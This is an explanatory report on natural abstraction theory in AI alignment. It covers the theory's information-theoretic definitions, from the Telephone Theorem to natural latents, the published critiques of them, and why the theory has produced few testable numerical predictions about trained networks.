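# Why natural abstraction theory has yielded few quantitative predictions about trained networks

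## What does the theory claim, and what would count as a prediction?

Natural abstraction theory is a line of research in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has developed most of it since about 2020, later with David Lorell. Its central claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the world has compact summaries that a wide range of cognitive systems, from people to artificial neural networks, learn to use. "Tree" and "temperature" would be such summaries, because each leaves out nearly everything about the atoms involved and keeps what helps to predict things elsewhere. Wentworth built the theory partly to test this claim on trained networks. So far, he and others have produced definitions and theorems, but very few numerical predictions that measurements on a network could confirm or refute.

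### A gas in a box

The standard example is a gas. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, John Wentworth describes molecules bouncing around in a closed box. Any real observer is somewhat uncertain about their velocities, and every collision multiplies that uncertainty, so forecasts about individual molecules soon become worthless. The collisions leave the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box unchanged. An observer who knows these three quantities can do no better than the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the textbook formula for how likely each speed is, because everything else about the starting state has become useless for prediction.

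A second account, *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, describes the loss of information in terms of digits. A molecule's exact position has infinitely many decimal places, and instruments measure only the first few. As the molecules collide, the large-scale motion comes to depend on later and later digits, which nobody has measured. A superintelligence's instruments would also have finite precision, so it would end up with the same conserved quantities and the same forecast as a human physicist. Energy is a "natural" summary in the sense that the reason for using it lies in the gas, whoever the observer is.

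The gas is an easy case, though, because physicists knew its conserved quantities long before anyone had a theory of abstraction. The example doesn't show how to find the summary of a system whose conserved quantities are unknown. *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* ends with a request for a way to handle quantities between fully conserved and fully scrambled, where most everyday concepts presumably fall.

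### Two hypotheses under one name

Wentworth's statements of the hypothesis combine several claims. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gave three: many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans use, and they come from information that stays relevant at a distance. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) divide the material into two hypotheses. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that natural abstractions are best described mathematically as functions of information that one can recover from many separate parts of a system.

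Their running example is a rotating gear. Different observers may track its angle, speed, mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it. Universality therefore starts from the claim that most systems use information from the same small pool. It also includes the claim that this information divides into roughly separate pieces. A system could in principle track any of infinitely many weighted sums of the gear's speed and temperature, but the theory claims that actual systems track speed and temperature separately. Jenner and colleagues add that a general-purpose system can learn an abstraction it lacks once it encounters an example (someone who has never seen snow needs only a few), and that the claims cover both humans and machine-learning models.

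The boundaries of that class are unclear. In 2022, AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Wentworth which agents he meant, and Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not cover that question yet. His working guess in 2023 was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures".

The gear also illustrates redundancy. Anyone can calculate its rotation speed from any small patch of metal by averaging the velocities of the atoms there and allowing for the distance to the axle, but the velocity of a single atom can't be recovered from a distant patch. Under the redundant information hypothesis, every natural abstraction is a function of widely recoverable information. Such information is scarce because interactions are local and noise erases most signals. But not every function of this information is a natural abstraction. A weighted sum of the gear's rotation speed and temperature, for example,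 is also recoverable from every patch but is not supposed to be natural.

Evidence can support universality while counting against the redundant information hypothesis. For example, two networks might agree on a concept that depends on a fact recorded in only one place. Researchers measure the similarity of networks without using Wentworth's mathematics, and Jenner and colleagues found that evidence mixed. Image networks often develop similar internal circuits, but Chughtai, Chan and Nanda reported in 2023 that networks with the same architecture, fed the same data in the same order, learned different representations for one family of algebra tasks. Results like these are evidence about universality but not about the redundant information hypothesis.

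### Why trained networks

In April 2021 Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, which he regarded as mainly an empirical claim. Jenner and colleagues read much of the theory that followed as groundwork for the test, which took longer to arrive than Wentworth expected. He wanted a tool that finds the abstractions in a given system, so that one could check whether different networks had learned the same abstractions and whether people use them too.

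The theory was motivated by alignment. A trained network is a huge collection of numbers that no programmer wrote, and nobody can simply read off what it has learned. If networks and people share concepts, then those numbers contain a representation of "tree", and Wentworth said in the AXRP interview that it should be possible to find it with the right mathematics. His plan in the 2025 update is to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target, then "retarget the search" by pointing the system's own problem-solving machinery at that concept. Jenner and colleagues note that in an especially lucky world, human values are among the shared concepts, and even crude alignment methods might work. If universality is false, researchers may do better to work on making AI systems use human concepts.

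Trained networks are also attractive as evidence about the hypothesis. One of Wentworth's arguments for it is that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting million-bit pictures into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by brute force would take something like 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies must therefore start with a strong expectation about which rules words are likely to refer to. This is hard to dispute, but babies all have human brains, and agreement among human minds is, as Jenner and colleagues say, only weak evidence about minds in general. A network is a different kind of learner, and researchers can inspect its internals and retrain it as often as they like. Wentworth's 2025 update therefore proposes training a network on images or video of the physical world, working out what it represents internally,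 and repeating this with other architectures and data to see what recurs.

### Measuring information with a bag of coins

We need half a dozen terms to put numbers on any of this, and an example with two bent coins illustrates them all. One coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the other lands tails nine times in ten. You draw one from a bag without looking and flip it repeatedly.

A random variable is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. The first flip, X1, is a random variable, with heads and tails equally likely before you see it. A latent variable, written Λ, is an unobserved quantity included in a model to explain the observed ones. Here Λ is which coin you are holding.

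Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits, where the sum runs over the possible values of X. The first flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does Λ. If somebody tells you which coin you hold, your uncertainty about a flip drops to 0.47 bits. This drop is the mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once you know Y. A flip and the coin's identity share 0.53 bits. Two flips share only 0.32 bits with each other, because each is a noisy clue to the coin.

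Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't change the probabilities you assign to the other. Before you know the coin, a head on the first flip raises the probability of a head on the second from 50% to 82%. Once you know the coin, the result of the first flip doesn't change that probability, so the flips are independent given Λ.

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)), measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average penalty, in bits, for expecting Q when the truth is P. The penalty is 0.53 bits per flip if you take the heads-heavy coin for a fair one, but 0.74 if you take a fair coin for the heads-heavy one, so the order of P and Q matters.

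The bag also illustrates the theory. You can identify the coin equally well from flips 1 to 50 or from flips 51 to 100, and its identity accounts for all the dependence between flips. A natural latent, the central object of Wentworth and Lorell's later work, is a latent variable that has both properties, at least approximately.

*maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* considers a function with a million yes-or-no inputs, whose output for each combination of inputs was set by a coin flip. Suppose you know the function and all but 50 of the inputs. The unknown inputs leave 2^50 possible combinations, each with its own coin flip, so the share of "yes" outputs among them is within about 2^−26 of one half. You therefore know less than a millionth of a billionth of a bit about the output. Almost all functions with many inputs lose information this way, so quantities you can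 still estimate when some inputs are unknown, like the energy of the gas, are rare and worth looking for.

### What a prediction about a network needs

In his talk slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes a wide range of cognitive architectures converging on "approximately the same abstract concepts". Testing this claim on a network requires specifying what to compare and how close is close enough. The rest of this report applies a four-part standard for predictions, drawn from ordinary scientific practice. Neither Wentworth nor his critics proposed it, and he might well object that it comes too early for a young theory.

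1. A stated choice of variables, in the world and in the network. Jenner and colleagues give the case of two particles that are always on the same side of a line's midpoint. Described by their two positions, they share information. Described by their centre of mass and the distance between them, they need not share any.
2. A score that somebody can actually compute from the data at hand.
3. A threshold fixed before the measurement. Otherwise both the similar circuits and the dissimilar algebra networks fit "approximately the same".
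4. A right answer, known independently, against which to compare the result.

An invented prediction can show what the four look like together. Researchers simulate fifty identical discs that bounce without friction in a box of fixed size, and give each run a different total energy. They train ten networks, of at least two designs, to take in the discs' starting positions and velocities and give odds for the speed of one chosen disc after a thousand collisions per disc. The variables are those starting values and the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) in the last layer before the output. The researchers sort the runs into sixteen equally likely energy classes, so that the class carries 4 bits, and fit a linear decoder that guesses the class from the activations. They fit a second decoder to guess whether the chosen disc started in the left or right half of the box, a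 1-bit fact that chaos wipes out. The score is the number of bits each decoder recovers on fresh runs, for which the simulation supplies the correct answers. The prediction is that in all ten networks the decoders recover at least 3.5 bits about the energy and at most 0.05 bits about the starting side.

A single network that encoded only 2 bits about the energy, or half a bit about the starting side, would refute this prediction. The energy part is a weak test, because a network needs the energy to do the task well, and any physicist would have guessed that without the theory. The starting side is a stronger test, because nothing in the training forces a network to discard useless information.

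In *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the appendix to their critique, Jenner, Lang and Chan sketched an experiment that specifies part of what a prediction needs. It uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and its variables are the 784 pixels. One first trains a model that assigns a probability to every image, then searches for the lowest-entropy function Λ of the image that makes the pixels independent of one another given Λ. They hoped Λ would amount to the digit's value plus something about the writing style. This gives the experiment a score, though they warned that it might prove intractable. They set no threshold, and suggested looking at whether the outputs for different digits cluster. The images are labelled by digit but not by style, so only the digit has a right answer. They also conceded that if Λ came out in an illegible code, it would be hard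 to distinguish a meaningless result from one that is merely difficult to read. They said the sketch was not ready to run and offered it as a starting point for others.

The theory has produced few quantitative predictions about trained networks, but this does not count against the hypothesis itself. Although Jenner and colleagues criticise the theorems as evidence, they think that intuition and examples support many of the key claims. They cite networks in which researchers have found recognisable human concepts, such as trees in an image generator and chess concepts in the game-playing program AlphaZero. These findings are evidence for universality, but no one had predicted them using a number derived from the theory, and a network without the concept of a tree would not have contradicted any theorem.

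## Why could the first definitions not be computed?

Between 2020 and 2022, Wentworth defined natural abstractions in several ways. Each definition came with a quantity that one could in principle calculate for a simulated world or a trained network, but the calculation was feasible only for very simple systems. Wentworth looked for theorems that would reduce the computation, but the ones he found apply to infinitely long chains or infinitely large systems, and every simulation and network is finite.

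### Information that matters far away

Wentworth's 2020 post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* begins with examples of details people can ignore. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer thinks about two numbers and ignores the exact voltages in the arithmetic circuit, because they make no difference to anything more than a few microns away. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan her route through the streets of Los Angeles without knowing the streets of San Francisco, as long as she knows which highway she will take and roughly when she will arrive.

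The definition takes a set of variables and, for each variable Xi, a list of the others that count as nearby. A summary f(Xi) must keep all the information that Xi carries about variables that are not nearby, so that P(X_far | f(Xi)) = P(X_far | Xi) after averaging over the nearby variables. Wentworth left the choice of neighbourhood to the application. The requirement is also exact, and one reader asked how it would apply to row hammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip disturbs the charges in the next row. Those charges are almost always irrelevant at a distance, but the definition doesn't allow for rare exceptions.

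The test project of 2021 depended on computing such summaries. Wentworth wanted to simulate something realistic in detail and count how many numbers it takes to summarise what matters far away. He also wanted to train a predictor in a simulated environment with known abstractions and look for them inside it. His progress report that September, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, explained why neither experiment could start. The direct method has to average over every uncertain quantity between the place being summarised and the distant one, and in general this problem is #P-complete. (#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has, which is at least as hard as asking whether it has any.) In the discussion under the report, he clarified that the problem is hard for arbitrary networks of dependencies and arbitrary choices of variables. Some systems are easy to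 compute. A simple chain needs only one small matrix multiplication per link, but a realistic simulation is not guaranteed to be that easy.

Even writing the answer down can be impossible. Wentworth gives the example of recording how patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on patches in another. If each patch has ten possible states, a hundred patches have 10^100 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Human brains don't store a table that large, so he reasoned that a more compact representation must exist.

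Wentworth already had a method that worked for linear systems, in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus noise. If the noise is normally distributed, a table of how strongly each pair of variables varies together describes the spread of all the variables and their dependence on one another. For a thousand variables, the table has about half a million entries, which a computer can handle easily. He planned to treat more complicated systems as approximately linear within small regions, run experiments on them, and use the results to guide the theory.

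This plan failed because of chaos. Two rules for changing a number between 0 and 1 show why. The first doubles the number at each step. The second also doubles it but then drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. Over a short stretch both rules amount to multiplying by two, and their linear approximations are identical. Yet under the first rule you can always work back to the starting number, while the second deletes one binary digit at each step, so after thirty steps a starting measurement accurate to nine decimal places is useless for prediction. This difference appears only when you look at the whole range. Wentworth made the same point geometrically, noting that a chaotic system keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began, along a loop that runs outside any small region. If you study only that region, you can measure how fast neighbouring paths separate, but you can't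 work out which information the chaos destroys.

### Passing a message down a line

Wentworth then returned to theory. His main result of 2021 was *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Information about a toaster's temperature reaches a thermometer some distance away through successive layers of air. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so any information about the inside must pass through it to reach the outside. Nested blankets form a Markov chain, M1 → M2 → M3 and so on, in which each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

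The theorem is that for any such chain there are functions f1, f2, ... such that fn(Mn) contains all of layer n's information about M1, and fn(Mn) and fn+1(Mn+1) become equal as n goes to infinity.

1. Passing a message on can't add information about the original, so I(M1; Mn) never rises from one layer to the next. It can't fall below zero either. If it starts out finite, it must therefore approach some limit.
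2. Near the limit, each step loses almost nothing. The loss in one step equals I(M1; Mn | Mn+1), which is what layer n could still tell you about M1 if you already knew layer n+1. When this is close to zero, the two layers support nearly the same conclusions about M1.
3. Let fn(Mn) be P(M1 | Mn), the probabilities that someone who sees layer n should assign to the possible original messages. By step 2, these probabilities hardly change between late layers.

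Wentworth called the equality in the limit a "deterministic constraint". When the layers are snapshots of the box of gas at successive times, the constraints are the conservation laws. He was excited that this might reduce the computation needed. Finding quantities that are equal in neighbouring layers requires solving equations, which can be difficult but is much easier than averaging over all the noise in between. The functions fn would also serve as compact "features", in place of the enormous table for the chair.

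An example with a single bit shows how little the theorem requires. Someone flips a fair coin and passes the result down a line of people, each of whom has some fixed chance of reporting the opposite of what they heard. The table gives the number of bits the last report carries about the original flip.

| Chance of error per step | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 100 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
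| 10% | 0.53 | 0.08 | under 10^−19 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0 |
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The theorem holds in every row. With a 10% error rate, a report of "heads" after five steps makes it 66% likely that the coin landed heads. After more steps, the probability approaches 50% whatever the report, and a constant 50% is the same at every layer. Without errors, the probability is always 0% or 100%, and it also stays the same from one layer to the next. If a million-bit message arrived intact, the theorem would still hold, but the "summary" would be as long as the message.

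The theorem therefore puts no bound on the size of what survives, and Wentworth needed such a bound. Leon Lang made a similar complaint in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, calling his own summary uncharitable. He wrote that it is a tautology that P(M1 | Mn) is all you need to keep to predict M1, and that the rest of the theorem amounts to the fact that you can't keep losing information for ever. He had no idea how to find quantities like pressure or average length in a general system. Lang also pointed out that the theorem concerns predictions about one fixed variable, M1, so somebody who wants to predict many different distant things may need to keep more.

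Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, and in February 2022 he called the claim that such summaries exist "basically proven". When Jenner and colleagues objected that the theorems left out the summaries' dimension, he agreed that he had been overexcited. He explained that physics had led him to assume there would be few deterministic constraints, and that this was arguably not true in general.

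The middle row of the table shows a different problem. With an error rate of one in a thousand, more than half a bit remains after a hundred steps, so an observer at that distance has good reason to keep track of the coin. But in the limit no information about the coin survives, so the theorem gives the same result for this chain as for one that garbles the message almost at once. Jenner and colleagues think most interesting concepts are like this coin, useful at moderate distances but lost in the limit. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters to a person standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information long before it could reach the next galaxy.

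For finite chains, the argument still limits how many steps can lose much information. The total loss can't exceed the entropy of the original message, so at most ten steps can each lose more than a tenth of a bit of a one-bit message. Wentworth described an unpublished variant to Jenner and colleagues. It removes variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about some target. With enough variables, it must reach a plateau where the next removal loses very little. He conjectured that interesting abstractions are found at such plateaus. But whoever does the measuring must choose how small a loss counts as a plateau, and the argument guarantees only that a plateau exists, not that the information left there corresponds to a concept anyone uses.

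### Redrawing the variables

The constraints in the Telephone Theorem need to be exact only in the limit, and Wentworth's example of this suggested his next definition. In the example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. They do the same with each new piece, and so on, making a small independent error in every cut. No string ever matches its parent exactly, but information about the original length survives indefinitely because the errors average out over a growing number of strings. The lone coin flip had no copies to preserve it in this way. If the original lengths are normally distributed with a spread ten times the cutting error, the first pair of strings carries 3.8 bits about the original, and the strings still carry 3.3 bits in the limit of infinitely many generations.

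In February 2022 Wentworth therefore defined abstractions as redundant information and gave a procedure for finding it. The procedure starts with values for all the variables, X1 to Xn. It then repeatedly picks a variable at random and replaces its value with one drawn from its probability distribution given all the others. A redrawn patch of the gear will turn at the same speed as the other patches, but the original jiggling of its individual atoms is lost. The amount of redundant information is MI(X⁰; X^∞), the mutual information between the initial state of the whole system, X⁰, and its state after endless redrawing, X^∞.

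The resampling definition has an advantage over the Telephone Theorem because nobody has to choose which direction counts as "far away". Wentworth argued that any information that survives along a sequence of nested Markov blankets must also survive resampling, so one summary covers every such sequence. Jenner and colleagues found the argument plausible but couldn't confirm that it can be made into a proof.

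The procedure is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from complicated distributions. Statisticians rely on the fact that its samples eventually stop depending on the starting point. With finitely many variables, and no combination of values ruled out, this dependence disappears entirely, so MI(X⁰; X^∞) is zero. Suppose the system consists of a coin and a written record of how it landed, with a 10% chance that the record is wrong. Repeatedly redrawing the coin from the record and then the record from the coin reproduces the top row of the table, and in the limit no information about the starting values remains.

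Wentworth therefore assumed infinitely many variables, but the result then depends on whether the number of variables or the number of redrawing rounds goes to infinity first. His example is a stick whose length you measure many times. Each round moves the average measurement by roughly the error of one measurement divided by the square root of the number of measurements. With 10,000 measurements, each accurate to about a millimetre, the average drifts by 0.1 mm in a hundred rounds and by a centimetre in a million. The length is therefore nearly "conserved" at first but eventually lost. For a finite system such as a network, the answer depends on the number of rounds, which the definition doesn't specify. Wentworth wrote that he was ignoring these subtleties in the hope that a mathematician would tidy them up.

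The definition also counts too much information as redundant. If a system contains every variable exactly twice, redrawing one variable at a time preserves all of its information. Jenner and colleagues note that redrawing several variables at once can avoid this, but then someone has to choose how many.

### The exponential-family shortcut

Wentworth hoped to avoid the brute-force calculation by proving that abstractions always take a convenient mathematical form. He started from the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics. Roughly, if a short summary of the data contains everything that the data reveal about some unknown parameters, however much data you collect, then the data must follow an exponential-family distribution. These have the form

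P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · h(X) · exp(U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(Xᵢ)),

where Θ stands for the parameters, each gᵢ is a function of one observation, h is a factor that doesn't depend on the parameters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A bent coin is the simplest case. A sequence of n flips with k heads has probability θ^k(1−θ)^(n−k), which equals (1−θ)^n · exp(k · log(θ/(1−θ))). Here gᵢ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the sum is the number of heads, and that one number is all you need to keep in order to estimate the bias θ.

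The classical theorem covers independent observations. Wentworth spent a couple of months generalising it to variables that each interact with a few neighbours, at the price of a limited number of exceptional terms that don't fit the form. In May 2022, in *Maxent and Abstractions*, he set out what he hoped would follow for abstractions:

P(X_L | X_H) = (1/Z) · P(X_L) · exp(λ(X_H) · Σ fᵢ).

X_L is the detailed state of a system, X_H is the abstract description, and each fᵢ involves only one low-level variable and its direct causes. If the formula were right, a researcher would only need to find the local functions fᵢ and a few numbers λ, instead of a table with 10^100 entries. Statistical mechanics already describes gases this way, with energy as one of the functions. Wentworth offered two partial arguments for the general formula and wrote that he had no fully satisfying one.

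Later in 2022 Wentworth reported a proof that treated the initial state X⁰ as the unknown parameters and the resampled state X^∞ as the data. The proof requires that variables that interact only with their neighbours at the start still do so after resampling, given the initial state. Wentworth had sketched a proof of that too, but in early 2023 he told Jenner and colleagues that it was wrong. By then he put the chance that the whole exponential-family statement was false at 80%. The generalised theorem is unaffected, and Jenner and colleagues wrote out a proof of it with only some technical conditions left to clarify, but it no longer has an established connection to abstractions.

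Even a correct link would have left the question of size open. In a reply under the Telephone Theorem post, Wentworth explained that the generalised theorem applies if long-range correlations are already low-dimensional. He was still looking for simple conditions that would ensure this.

### Soares's review

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had once pursued a similar idea, questioned Wentworth at length on these points. He published his conclusions in 2023 as *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*. Soares liked Wentworth's intuitions and thought the theorems could plausibly be repaired, but he found the technical results oversold.

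Soares mainly objected to a version of the resampling theorem. Let F(X) be everything that resampling conserves. The theorem is that, once you know F(X), variables sufficiently far along any infinite sequence carry vanishingly little information about any other fact with finite entropy. Soares found a counterexample in which the sequence repeats the same variable. Wentworth answered that the variables must all be distinct, so the theorem needs infinitely many of them. Soares then constructed an infinite case in which the mutual information in the limit differs from the limit of the mutual informations in ever larger finite cases, and Wentworth accepted that this can happen. A very large finite system may therefore behave quite differently from the infinite one. The same is true of the measured stick, whose length eventually drifts for any finite number of measurements and stays fixed only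 for an infinite number.

Soares wanted an account of concepts such as "window", and there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth had claimed to follow a physicist's standards of rigour, but Soares objected that physicists use equations that work in finite cases and ignore mathematicians who complain about infinity. Wentworth's mathematics worked at infinity and gave no interesting result for any finite case. I think this is the most damaging criticism for anyone who hopes to measure abstractions in a network, because researchers can measure only finite cases.

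Soares's other objection was that the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem assumes a short summary of the data exists, which he thought was the thing that needed explaining. Wentworth had been conflating two quantities, the information Θ that makes distant things independent and the summary G of what local observations reveal about Θ. A small Θ doesn't guarantee a small G. Suppose you measure a stick repeatedly and your errors follow the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that averaging doesn't help. The stick's length is a single number, but no smooth summary shorter than the full list of measurements preserves all the information they contain about it. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap in the theorems.

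Wentworth defended the lack of finite results to Jenner and colleagues by saying that he had withheld formality on purpose. He said he had always thought finite approximations were the right approach, but he didn't yet know the best way to handle them, and a rigorous proof in the wrong setting would have been wasted effort. So he sketched proofs at the level of precision he expected to carry over. Jenner sympathised, but he expected turning the ideas into non-trivial finite statements to be most of the work, whereas Wentworth's posts had given him the impression that a large part of the theory was done. Wentworth conceded that the finite case had proved harder than he expected when he wrote most of those posts. In the comments on Soares's review, he wrote that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty". His later definition, the natural latent, applies to finite sets of variables and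 includes explicit error terms.

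## How much do redundancy and mediation leave undecided?

To justify its definition of a natural latent, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X and Y, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent must account for all the dependence between X and Y. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent, whatever it is, contains all the information in hers.

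Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's only if X alone and Y alone each determine her latent. X accounts for all the dependence between X and Y, because once you know X, Y adds no information about it. Bob may therefore use X itself as his latent, or he may use Y, and Alice's latent has to be a function of whichever he picks. Conversely, if X and Y each determine her latent, then it consists of information they share, and Bob's latent has to contain that information to account for their dependence.

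This reasoning is exact, but real variables meet the conditions only approximately. The definition then leaves several decisions to whoever does the measuring.

### The conditions for two variables

For observed variables X and Y and a latent Λ, the errors are as follows.

- The mediation error is I(X;Y|Λ), the number of bits X and Y still tell you about each other once you know Λ.
- The stochastic redundancy errors are I(Λ;Y|X) and I(Λ;X|Y). I(Λ;Y|X) is what Y could still tell you about Λ if you already knew X.
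- The deterministic redundancy errors are H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y). H(Λ|X) is all the uncertainty about Λ that remains once you know X.

A natural latent's mediation error and two redundancy errors are each at most ε, and all three are zero in an exact one. Each error is the KL divergence between the actual distribution and the one you get by imposing the corresponding condition (Jensen-Shannon divergence would give different numbers).

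In the bag of bent coins, let X be the first flip, Y the second, and Λ the identity of the coin. The mediation error is zero. After one flip, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin remain, and this is the deterministic redundancy error. The other flip would remove 0.21 of those bits, and this reduction is the stochastic redundancy error. If X is instead flips 1 to 50 and Y is flips 51 to 100, both redundancy errors fall below 10^−11 bits.

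The deterministic error is always at least as large as the stochastic error, because Y can't remove more uncertainty about Λ than remains once X is known. So a latent that passes the deterministic test also passes the stochastic test with the same ε, but the reverse is not true.

### Changes to the redundancy condition

In their early posts on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell required only that the observed variables still give nearly as much information about Λ when one of them is left out. For example, 999 rolls of a biased die tell you nearly as much about its bias as 1,000 rolls. This condition applies widely but gives weak numerical guarantees, so they moved to a stronger one, which requires any single variable to be enough. Water at equilibrium in a bucket meets the stronger condition because a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the bucket.

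The change makes no difference for two variables, because leaving out one is the same as keeping only one. It makes a large difference in a test system of Wentworth and Lorell's, which has 24 measurements of an unknown number θ. θ has a standard normal distribution, and each measurement has a random error with half the standard deviation of θ. Leaving out one measurement loses 0.03 bits of information about θ. Keeping only one loses 2.14 bits, because the variance of the estimate of θ is then 19 times its variance with all 24. With a threshold of one bit, θ is a natural latent under the early condition but not under the stronger one.

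*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* made a further change, from stochastic to deterministic errors. An August 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, gives a simple case where the two differ. Suppose the possible values of X and Y fall into blocks, so that X and Y always belong to the same block but are otherwise independent. The block label is then an exact natural latent. If you append ten coin flips unrelated to X and Y to the label, the stochastic errors are still zero, because Y provides no further information about the flips once you know X. The deterministic errors are ten bits each, because you can't infer the flips from either X or Y.

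A reader of that post gave a more everyday example, in which the temperature of a room determines both whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely temperatures, and both signs appear at the eight lowest. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing new about the temperature from your skin, so the stochastic errors are zero. But you still don't know which of eight temperatures it is, so the deterministic errors are three bits. Replacing the temperature with "cold or warm" reduces the deterministic errors to zero. Another reader pointed out that this works only if the mirror and the skin react at about the same temperature.

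Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that one can always replace a stochastic natural latent with a deterministic one that is nearly as good. The August 2025 post contained a proof, but one of its steps was invalid, and a new proof took another year.

The choice between the versions matters when analysing data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains that the stochastic version is relatively easy to look for. You look for three observed variables such that any two are independent given the third. Each is then a stochastic natural latent for the other two, so you don't have to search through possible latents. In the same post, Wentworth and Lorell expected to "largely abandon" stochastic latents in favour of deterministic ones. They planned to use such triples as a starting point for computing the deterministic relation between the variables. This plan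 relied on the theorem they believed they had just proved.

### When is an error small?

Wentworth and Lorell write that some distributions have no natural latent to within a given error. They call some natural latents "interesting" or "nontrivial" but don't give a number that separates these from the others. When a reader of one of their introductory posts asked how three flips of a coin differ in principle from 1,000, the answer was that three flips just give a much worse approximation.

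Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who found the flaw in the 2025 proof, pointed out that two kinds of latent are available for every pair of variables X and Y. One is a copy of either variable. If Λ = Y, then Y determines Λ, and X and Y are independent given Λ, so two of the three errors are zero. The remaining error is H(Λ|X), which equals H(Y|X). Copying X instead gives an error of H(X|Y). The other kind is a constant, such as Λ = 7. A constant has no uncertainty, so both redundancy errors are zero, but it captures none of the information X and Y share, so the mediation error is their full mutual information, I(X;Y).

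Every pair of variables therefore has a deterministic natural latent with an error of at most

min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)].

A copy does well when the variables are closely related, and a constant does well when they are nearly independent. Neither summarises anything.

Two fair bits that disagree 10% of the time share 0.53 bits of information, and each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other. A latent that copies one of the bits therefore has an error of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.53 for a constant latent. An experimenter who reports a natural latent for this pair with an error of about 0.47 bits has learned nothing, because copying one bit gives the same error for any such pair. I(X;Y) and H(Y|X) always add up to H(Y), so the smaller of them is at most half of H(Y). Since H(Y) is at most one bit for a yes-or-no variable, every pair of such variables would meet a threshold of half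 a bit.

Harwood and Gillen checked whether a better-chosen latent could do much better. For a family of distributions with a parameter α, running from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for none, they searched numerically for the latent with the lowest total of mediation and redundancy errors. The best deterministic score stayed close to the trivial bound throughout. At low α, the optimiser's solution was a copy of one variable, and around α = 0.1 it switched to a constant. The best stochastic latents followed roughly the same pattern but had noticeably lower scores in the middle of the range, where both I(X;Y) and H(Y|X) are high. Judging by eye from their graph, Harwood and Gillen thought the best deterministic score was never more than twice the best stochastic one. Above α = 1/3, the two scores were equal. They tried other families and got similar results.

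These were small systems with little structure to find, so the search doesn't show that natural latents are always trivial. In Wentworth and Lorell's introductory example, which has plenty of structure, Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy of the green ones, and Bob adds purple lines of his own. Suppose the green lines carry 100 bits and each person's purple lines carry another 100. A latent that copies one whole picture has an error of 100 bits, and so does a constant latent. The green lines alone have an error of zero, because they are exactly what the two pictures share. But an optimiser that minimises the errors will return a copy or a constant whenever nothing better exists, and we can't detect this from the low score alone.

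The two fair bits also show that two reasonable ways of combining the errors can favor different latents. Suppose both bits are noisy readings of a hidden bit, their common cause, and each is wrong 5.3% of the time, so that they disagree 10% of the time. The hidden bit has a mediation error of zero and deterministic redundancy errors of 0.30 bits each. The copy, which just duplicates one of the observed bits, has a mediation error of zero and redundancy errors of zero and 0.47 bits. The hidden bit is better if you judge a latent by its largest error, but the copy is better if you add the errors up, as Harwood and Gillen did, because its total is 0.47 bits and the hidden bit's is 0.60. Wentworth and Lorell state their conditions with a single ε that limits each redundancy error separately, which corresponds to judging by the largest.

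An error of half a bit would be worthless for a pair of fair bits, but it can be a good result in a richer system. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol starts out considering every bias of a coin between 0 and 1 equally likely, then flips it 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Her two batches share about 3.9 bits, so a constant has an error of 3.9 bits, while a copy of a whole batch has an error of several hundred. The coin's bias does much better than either, with a mediation error of zero and stochastic redundancy errors of about half a bit each. The half bit arises because a second batch halves the variance of her estimate, and it stays the same however long the batches are.

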